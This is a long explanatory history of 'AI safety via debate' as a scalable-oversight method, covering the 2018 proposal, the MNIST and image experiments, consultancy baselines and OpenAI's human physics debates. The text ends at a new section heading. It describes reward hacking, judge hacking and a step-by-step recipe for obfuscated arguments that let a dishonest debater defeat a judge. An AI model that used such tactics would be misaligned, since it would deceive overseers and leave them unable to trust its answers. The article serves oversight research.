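# AI safety via debate, 2018–2026: from a training proposal to human-judged experiments and back to training

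## The 2018 proposal: training AI systems by having them debate

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two copies of a system argue before a judge, who picks the winner, and the verdict is the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who could not have found the right answer alone might still recognise it after hearing two strong opponents attack each other's mistakes.

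The proposal belongs to a field called scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check directly. It is largely unrelated to another technique called debate, in which several language models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate for oversight differs in having a judge decide which answer or claim is correct.

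### Where human feedback runs out

Developers can train an AI system on some tasks by having it imitate people, who might label images or steer a robot arm towards a block. Other tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate, but people can still judge the results. For example, hardly anyone could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. For such tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare the system's outputs and the training algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely.

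Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks where people cannot even judge the result. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the reader to notice, or a system's behaviour may be too complicated to follow. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of a computer security agent and an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

In RLHF, the training algorithm has access only to raters' scores, not to the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task.

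One remedy is to train a system both to answer questions and to point out flaws in answers. But a claimed flaw may not be real, and a person who could not check the answer may be no better at checking the criticism. So the criticism has to be criticized too, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this series, with the agents making arguments and pointing out flaws in them until the judge knows enough to decide.

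### The game, step by step

In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent maximizes its own chance of winning.

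The judge works from a plain instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It should not stop just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. Strong players argue the one line that decides the question instead of listing every consideration about the two places. An agent that abandons its line, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed Hawaii, should lose.

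Two rules distinguish this from a school debating contest. No one assigns the agents a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood. And an agent needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims to win, even if the opponent made several. Otherwise the debate would have to cover every branch of the argument and would no longer be short. This second rule works less well for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point. A weak point is then open to attack only if the debater overstated it.

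The agents learn through self-play, in which copies of one model train by playing against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned Go, chess and shogi this way, and Irving and colleagues treat Go as a debate. A novice who cannot tell whether AlphaZero's opening move is good can still watch two copies play out the game and count the score at the end. Self-play also gives each agent an opponent of suitable strength, since the agent's task gets harder as its copy improves.

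Once trained, the agent can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate, because the debates were only needed to train it. *Debate training* means updating a model's weights with the outcome of debates as the reward. In *inference-time debate*, people or fixed models debate to help a judge decide a particular question, and no debater learns from the result. Transcripts of the two can look identical, and much of the later literature is about inference-time debate but takes its motivation from debate training.

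A person could not judge every debate in a long training run, so Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model could be weaker than the debaters.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods will find something close to that equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures, so that developers have no reason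 to prefer the unsafe kind.

### What perfect play could achieve

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. Working alone, H can answer questions in the class P. If one agent gives H a piece of evidence x to check, H can answer questions in the class NP, which includes P. The answer to such a question q is yes if some x exists for which H(q, x) = 1. This case corresponds to training a single agent on a judge's approval.

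If an opponent, Bob, may reply with y, Alice wins only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y that Bob could choose, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all", which potentially allows a harder class of questions. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps solves it. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result turns every PSPACE problem into an alternating formula of this sort, and the debate is that formula played as a game.

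For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. Under the paper's protocol, Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half to dispute. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
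|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | | |

The judge checks four small sums, to see that the counts for each pair of halves add up to the count above them, and then tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has looked at only one of the full tree's sixteen endpoints. If Alice had said six and split every range honestly, the last check would have favoured her whichever number Bob led the debate to. With numbers of 100 binary digits, the tree would have 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, but the judge would need only 100 sums and one primality test.

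Following a single path gives the right result only if the players choose the path well. If Bob had disputed the range 0–7, where Alice's count of four is correct, the debate would have ended on a true claim and Alice would have won with a false total. Bob has to know which half contains the error, so the theorem assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and that the designer can choose to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues present the argument as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem does establish that, in principle, the weakness of the judge need not limit what the training can teach.

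### Doubts in the original paper

A long part of the paper deals with what might go wrong once people and real training algorithms replace the ideal ones.

The paper raises several concerns about the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate also follows only one line of argument, which may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. The paper suggests taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who prove good at judging, and having judges practice. People may also fail to understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One agent names the first faulty lemma, and the debate narrows to a single inference, whose logical form the judge can check without knowing what its terms mean.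 They expect readers to find this procedure uncomfortable, and ask whether an agent could slip in a step that merely looks logical. Some judgements also depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together. Focusing on one piece works when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but may not work otherwise.

Other doubts concern training. Two agents could both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then lose to the first copy that starts lying again. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles but is not guaranteed to. Debating well might also take more model capacity than knowing the answer, which would leave debate-trained systems weaker than their competitors.

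Most people's first objection is that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues share this concern, but they argue that the obvious fix, rewarding both agents whenever both seem honest, makes matters worse because the agents can collude on a consistent pair of lies. Only an opponent who is rewarded for exposing a falsehood has a reason to expose it. They add that agents trained in the standard way can already learn to fool their reward functions. That is a fair point about the alternatives, but the central claim about lying still needs evidence.

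### The MNIST experiment

The evidence for debate in 2018 was one small experiment. Language models could not yet hold a debate worth judging, and on most tasks no AI system surpassed people. OpenAI therefore let the debaters see something the judge could not, as a substitute for better reasoning.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues first trained to name the digit from a few random non-black pixels, and then froze. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

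In the debate version, two players, one honest and one lying, see the whole image. Each declares at the start which digit it will argue for. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. They cannot misreport a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead. The player whose digit gets the higher score from the network wins. The experimenters ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and counted the image as a win for honesty only if the honest player won all nine.

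The honest player won on 88.9% of the test images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. When the liar did not have to declare the false digit in advance and could win through any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Irving and colleagues connect this drop with the theory that a debater who must commit to a claim in advance leaves fewer arguments for the opponent to cover. The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, probably because the players could not reveal black pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 would be a black spot where an 8 has a stroke.

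The 2018 paper proposed training AI systems through debate, but it did not train any debaters. In this experiment, only the judge was trained, in advance and on random pixels. The debaters were a search program that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's network. The debates did not use language, and no weights changed as a result of them.

OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two human debaters see the picture, argue in ordinary language, and may each reveal a single pixel to a human judge. If the dishonest debater calls the cat's green eye a blade of grass, for example, they have to explain why there is no green above or below it. Staff played informally and found that the honest player usually won, but they reported no formal results.

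The MNIST experiment does not show how much of the gain from 59.4% to 88.9% came from debate. The 88.9% condition introduced both deliberate pixel selection and an opponent, and no condition had one player choosing the pixels unopposed.

### Consultancy, judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

That missing condition is now called *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single consultant argues for one answer, and nobody argues against it. In their version, the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where one person also deals with a single expert who may or may not be honest.

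Later studies use different forms of consultancy, which affects how to interpret their results. When a consultant is assigned its answer, a judge who believes everything it says will be right 50% of the time, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this version is probably a weak baseline. That paper also uses *open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks its own answer, so a trusting judge is exactly as accurate as the consultant. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses two other forms. *Ensembled consultancy* averages the judge's scores from two separate sessions, one for each answer. *Double consultancy* shows the judge both consultants' speeches together, so the only thing it lacks compared with debate is the chance to rebut.

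Studies also differ in how they measure success. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict matches the true answer. *Proposer accuracy* is how often the proposer, the player who offers an answer, is correct, regardless of the verdict. (In debates with unequal roles, the other player is a critic, who reviews or attacks the answer.) Judge accuracy can fall while proposer accuracy rises if the judge grows too suspicious and rejects many correct answers. Judge accuracy is the natural measure for inference-time debate, where the verdict is the product, while proposer accuracy suits debate training, because after training the user receives the answer and never sees a debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate training, uses proposer accuracy as its final measure for this reason.

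### The image experiment repeated in 2026

In 2026 a group of researchers ran an improved version of the image experiment with consultancy added. They used MNIST and two harder collections, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also made a "whitened" copy of each, with the simple statistical differences between classes removed. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed four to the judge, which was again a small network. The consultant could name any class and reveal the four cells that made that class most convincing. In the debates, an opponent chose two of the four cells. As in 2018, the players were untrained search procedures.

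The researchers first trained a judge on random cells and froze it, as in 2018. They then trained new judges on the evidence that each set-up produces. The table gives results for two of the six image sets. The first row shows judge accuracy, and the other rows show proposer accuracy.

| Condition | MNIST | Whitened Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, four random cells | 60.6% | 55.6% |
| Answer from averaging the judge over all sets of four cells | 93.5% | 72.5% |
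| Consultancy, frozen judge | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| Two-turn debate, frozen judge | 95.3% | 73.3% |
| Consultancy, trained judge | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Two-turn debate, trained judge | 93.4–94.1% | 75.4–76.2% |

With a frozen judge and players at full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six image sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. The researchers could also weaken the players by making them choose at random among their better moves. As the consultant grew stronger, its answers got worse because it found rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. In debate, answer quality stayed about the same as the players grew stronger.

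The second row of the table is less favourable to the 2018 result. The researchers averaged the judge's opinions on all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, with no opponent and no strategic choice of evidence. On MNIST, this alone raised accuracy from 60.6% to 93.5%. Debate never beat this average by more than 2.9 points, even at the most favourable player strength. On judge accuracy, the measure closest to the one used in 2018, the full-strength consultant scored slightly higher than debate on MNIST, with 90.4% against 88.8% for two-turn debate and 89.9% for four-turn debate. Debate scored higher on the other five image sets.

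With trained judges, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges that could see the proposed class learned to trust it most of the time and to penalize the proposer when the cells exposed a lie. That was enough to keep a lone consultant as accurate as a debater. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates in almost every setting, and the researchers could not explain why.

The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% therefore looks less like a demonstration of the theory than it did in 2018. A few randomly chosen pixels were a very weak baseline, and much of the opponent's contribution was to protect a judge that had never been trained on selected evidence. That protection is valuable if future judges are exploitable, as human judges surely are. But the theorem describes a different benefit, in which debate expands the range of questions that even an error-free judge can decide.

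The repeat does not refute the theorem's mechanism either, and the researchers leave open whether debate would beat consultancy on other tasks. Alice and Bob break a disputed claim into smaller claims when they count primes, but revealing a cell does not do this, so neither image experiment tested the part of debate that the theory relies on most. A debate also reveals only four cells, and a player who wants the proposer to fail chooses two of them.

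### Three questions to ask of any debate study

Studies of debate can differ widely, so it helps to distinguish them by who debates (people, language models, or a search program), who judges (people or a model), and whether researchers trained the debaters or the judge on the debates.

| Study | Who debates | Who judges | What learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, MNIST | Search program | Small neural network | The judge, beforehand, on random pixels |
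| 2026 repeat | Search procedures | Small neural networks | The judge, beforehand or on the debates themselves |
| Michael and colleagues | People, and GPT-4 in a second condition | People | No model |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Two copies of one language model | A weaker language model, frozen | The debaters |

Only the last row describes debate training as proposed in 2018, except that a model replaces the human judge. Applying a finding from one row to another requires further argument. If debates between skilled people help human judges, that supports the claim about lying and refuting, but it doesn't show whether self-play would produce honest debaters. Similarly, training that improves a model's answers under a model judge doesn't show whether people would have judged those debates well. According to Arcadia Alignment,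 most public experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, and few have used it as a reward signal.

### The experiments the paper asked for

Irving and colleagues were plain about how little they had shown, and closed with a list of work to be done:

- **Better theory.** The complexity argument assumes judges without error and agents without limits on computation. They wanted models that relax both assumptions.
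- **Human experiments on value judgements.** Does debate lead biased judges to good conclusions on moral questions? They thought researchers could test this without waiting for capable language models, and named fairness and bias as possible subjects. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest picking a topic on which people's unaided answers are known to be skewed, and measuring how the skew changes as the debate gets longer.
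- **Machine-learning experiments that imitate human judges.** The MNIST game was one example, and they asked for others that avoid the difficulties of natural language. Self-play had succeeded in several games, but no theory said it would succeed in all of them.
- **Debates in natural language with real people**, "as soon as possible", if necessary in a restricted form of dialogue that the models of the time could manage.
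- **Work on how debate combines with other safety methods.** Debate does not deal with inputs designed to fool a network or with situations unlike the training data, and the training process could be unsafe even if its end point is not.

"AI safety via debate" also proposed starting without AI, by having people debate each other on subjects where the debaters have much more time than the judge, or expertise and information that the judge lacks. OpenAI called for such experiments in 2019. Studies that trained language models to debate followed in 2023 and 2024, and then in 2026 with more capable models.

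## OpenAI's experiments with human debaters and human judges, 2019–2020

### The case for leaving out the AI

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed starting experiments on debate without AI. Debate training can fail because the machine learning goes wrong or because people judge poorly, and they argued that research on the judges should not wait for better machine learning. AI systems of the time could debate only toy tasks, which might never reveal the weaknesses of human judgement.

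Irving and Askell's solution was to have people play the AI debaters and to keep the human judge. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, except that here nobody would be hidden. Such an experiment requires skill in social science but not in machine learning. They also expected its findings to remain useful if another training method replaced debate, because humans would not change.

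Irving and Askell thought of debate as amplifying the judge's strengths or weaknesses. If a judge can check facts but doesn't know where to look, an honest debater can point to the right place. If a judge readily accepts claims that confirm a prejudice, the debaters will learn to make those claims, and the verdicts may be worse than the judge's unaided opinion. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition. The range of ability between clear failure and clear success might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. They also did not know whether people were above or below the threshold.

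Irving and Askell expected some people to be better judges than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years, and brief training had improved forecasters in general. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They could be selective because they wanted to build a reliable procedure and did not need to describe how ordinary people behave.

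A debate experiment must test whether the *winning* strategy is honest. If honest debaters beat people who are bad at lying, the result is weak evidence about an AI system that has practised lying through millions of games. Human liars also give themselves away through their tone of voice or the time they take to invent details. Both problems make debate look better than it is, so a failure is more believable than a success. The experimenters must also choose a question whose answer they know and the judge doesn't. The judge must still be able to check some of what the debaters say, which would be impossible in a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw.

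OpenAI staff had already held a few informal debates about theoretical computer science. In one, about whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal, the layperson listening misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The layperson had so little chance to speak that the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could interrupt. The liar claimed that quantum computers can quickly solve satisfiability, the problem of whether any setting of a logical circuit's inputs makes its output true. The honest debater demanded the exact operation that the supposed algorithm used, then showed that it broke the rule that probabilities add up to one. All the judges picked the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. Irving later told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), that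 the 2018 design was mistaken in keeping the judge silent until the end.

### Physics questions and a 90% target

Irving hired Elizabeth Barnes to run larger-scale human experiments, which she did with him, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the aim in *Writeup* (2020) by comparing an AI system rewarded according to human ratings to a physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist would have an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers, and so would an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics. A game that got honest answers out of human experts might therefore also work as a training signal.

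Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead most people. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts while floating in water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount.) One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in short quotations. They preferred physics because judges had to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as judges of advanced AI systems would.

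The team originally planned a conventional study in which debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare these judges' accuracy with two baselines: judges who had seen only the question, and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or a wrong answer. The second baseline is close to what Michael and colleagues later called consultancy.

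The team dropped this plan for two reasons. Crowd workers rushed through the tasks, even after screening. More importantly, the debates did not work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, so a statistically significant gain over a baseline would have meant little. The team wanted to see the systematic advantage for honesty that the theory predicts. They set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with judges taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage.

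The new target made the work faster, because a few failed debates were enough to show that a set of rules needed changing. The team held debates, mostly with its own members and contractors, looked for ways the dishonest debater won, changed the rules and tried again. This produced detailed accounts of how debates fail, but no published success rates. Barnes told Filan in an April 2021 interview that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

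### Making the debaters stick to one claim

An honest debater is supposed to win by leading the judge to the flaw in the opponent's argument. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often keep the judge from seeing the flaw. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with, and both sides ended up repeating their best points.

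A smarter judge might not have helped. Barnes gave Filan the example of two physicists who each accuse the other of a mistake. A listener who doesn't understand the problem can only guess which accusation to pursue. The debaters understand the problem, so the rules should use their knowledge.

The team's first repair was recursion, in which each round of the debate is about one disputed point from the round before:

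1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four claims and no more than 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections are left, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

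The debaters wrote simultaneously because the team had noticed that whoever framed the question gained an advantage. A dishonest debater could break a problem down misleadingly using only true claims, and the honest debater would then spend the whole debate attacking that argument without presenting a better one.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), describe several later additions to the rules. One dealt with stalling. If a random draw decides who picks the next topic, a liar who wins the draw can return to the same question again and again, so that the debate never reaches a point the judge can settle. Under the revised rules, debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is will recover the cost on reaching it, but a liar facing a sound argument will keep paying for nothing. The other additions answered narrower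 problems:

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support, and the debate can move on to that |
| Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as "The king of France is bald" | The judge compares two answers to a question |
| A debater who claims 99.99% certainty, when the honest figure is 98%, will look better 98% of the time | The score depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities, and debaters maximize their expected score |
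| The honest debater knows that one of two claims is false, but not which | Debaters give the probability of the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |

### Cross-examining a debater's earlier self

Recursion also made ambiguity a worse problem. A short claim taken out of context can often mean several things, and a dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning is convenient. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make water spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. When the opponent challenged either step, the debater could defend it using the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater could point this out, but the explanation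 took a lot of space and did not reliably convince judges.

The second repair was cross-examination. The rules provide for saving a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so it can't tell which meaning would be more useful. If the copy gives the same answer every time, the opponent attacks whichever step that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. The judge doesn't see the questioning or spend time on it until a debater quotes from it.

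Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right but 5 is counted twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of the other debater which meaning it intended, and then knows whether to attack the second count or the way the two counts are added.

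In the idealized theory, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work out the best play by searching through possible transcripts, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. In practice, debaters therefore cannot settle an argument about something too large to describe in the transcript. NEXP contains problems whose "yes" answers may need exponentially long proofs. With cross-examination, the judge still reads only a few lines, but a debater has to behave as if it had written out the whole proof before the debate began, because the opponent can ask an uninformed copy of the debater about any single bit of it.

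The team could not save copies of human debaters, so it devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can restart the debate from the original statement, which relies on both sides acting in good faith. In another, debaters work in pairs, and a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question. Barnes told Filan that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with, and that it would be easier to use with AI systems than with people.

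### Obfuscated arguments

The team could not fix one failure, in which the honest debater was fairly certain that an argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. It first came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and the water from it would go further.

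Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of its many steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Under the rules, an argument stands unless the opponent finds a flaw in it, so the dishonest debater succeeds.

They use formal logic to show how a dishonest debater can hide a single error. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks an unrelated statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore wrong, but neither debater knows which.

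The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements B and C that are also 50% likely. The arrow in the table means "implies", and an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false.

| Claim | A false, B true | A false, B false | A true, C true | A true, C false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | **False** | True | True | True |
| (B → A) → A | True | **False** | True | True |
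| C → (A → F) | True | True | **False** | True |
| (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) | True | True | True | **False** |

There are now four claims, and in every case exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there would be 1,024 claims, still with one error. An honest debater guessing which half to follow each time would have one chance in 1,024 of reaching it, and after twenty rounds about one in a million. Obfuscation hides which half contains the error, whereas in the 2018 proposal's prime-counting example Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's error.

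Barnes and Christiano give a similar recipe for physics arguments, although these don't come in this form. The liar looks for a relevant claim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The liar asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has accumulated false claims to use as premises. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

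Telling judges to reject any argument that is too long to check would also rule out honest arguments. When Barnes and Christiano tried to write out some honest arguments in full, they had around 30 claims before they were halfway through. The debaters' confidence in any one claim differed by at most about 100% to 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A dishonest debater could also attack a long honest argument by insisting that it must contain an error somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other does not, and any step that someone checks is almost certainly correct.

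Even without the unlimited computing power that Irving and colleagues had assumed, there was reason to hope that a capable model's intuitions would lead it to the flaw. Barnes and Christiano came to think this too optimistic. They argued that if the debaters have realistic computing power, the idealized theory supports trusting only conclusions from a much smaller class of problems called MA. For these problems, someone can write out a proof of manageable length that a fast checker using random numbers can verify. MA is close to NP, which in the 2018 analysis needed only a single agent presenting evidence, without an opponent. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that if checking every step is feasible, each debater could write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge look for flaws.

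Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to follow, provided they are small compared with the computing used in training. It could also help with arguments robust enough that only many errors together would invalidate them. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

### What the failures meant for training

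The evidence for this pessimism is weaker than the account of the problem suggests. Barnes told Filan that the team had written some obfuscated arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown in experiments that the strategy works. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. She also said the drop to MA was fairly clear for arguments in which every step must hold, but she was unsure whether the team had the more complicated cases right.

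Barnes was nevertheless pessimistic, saying that obfuscation made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that debate would need to be combined with another method. Experts often trust a rule of thumb because it has worked many times before, even though they cannot give a step-by-step argument for it. AI models also learn such rules from their training data, and debate has no efficient way to check them. Christiano was working on a possible supplement, later called imitative generalization, in which people help decide which rules that fit the data are plausible. Barnes and Christiano thought theory and machine-learning experiments would suit this problem better than more experiments with people.

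By the time of the interview, Barnes had stopped working on debate. She said that she and Christiano mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems with it. They had been using debate as a convenient substitute for iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of a model, and a new model then learns to imitate the combined result. To act out an amplification tree with 30 sub-questions, researchers need 30 people who each see only one part, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. She thought Irving was more inclined to expect developers to use something like debate.

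In 2019 no model could have debated physics, so these failures did not stop a training run. Language models soon improved, and by October 2020 the team was recruiting people to work on GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, according to the post *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. The question is whether the failures were a good reason to hold off on training once it became possible.

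Barnes believed that changes to the rules had fixed the problems of evasion and ambiguity, and cross-examination is easier with software than with people. But the new rules created other difficulties for training. Barnes and colleagues noted that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own earlier copies, even though the opponent is also a copy of it. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never stabilize. They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. This makes honesty the best strategy, but it may not reward a model for becoming slightly less dishonest, and models learn by gradual improvement.

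Obfuscation was a better reason for caution. Training rewards whatever wins, so a model could learn to produce obfuscated arguments if they reliably fooled the judge or forced a draw. Barnes thought that people might be bad at inventing such arguments and that models trained to debate could become very good at it, so the physics debates could not show how serious the problem would be. Experiments with trained models could, and small ones would have carried little risk. Although the failures were a strong reason not to rely on debate to supervise a powerful system, they were not a strong reason to avoid training debaters for research.

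The experiments also do not show that debate would be a worse reward than the alternatives. The team dropped its baselines, so it could not compare a debate with a single expert's explanation. A method that falls well short of 90% on very confusing questions could still be a better training signal than asking people which answer they like. Barnes and Christiano also expected obfuscation to affect amplification, so obfuscation was not a reason to prefer amplification to debate.

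Barnes has since become less certain about what went wrong. Commenting in 2025 on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which proposes a form of debate designed to deal with obfuscation, she wrote that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But she still preferred experiments with well-trained judges and a demanding target to ones that test for a statistically significant gain over a baseline, because those need so many debates that each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that the experiments which followed the OpenAI work had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments.

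## Reading-comprehension debates judged by people at NYU and Anthropic, 2022–2024

OpenAI's team had dropped its baselines and never measured whether debates help people answer questions. The next researchers to study debate made that their main question. They began at New York University (NYU) and later worked with the AI company Anthropic and University College London. Samuel Bowman, who was affiliated with both NYU and Anthropic, co-wrote all four main studies.

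### Verdicts before training

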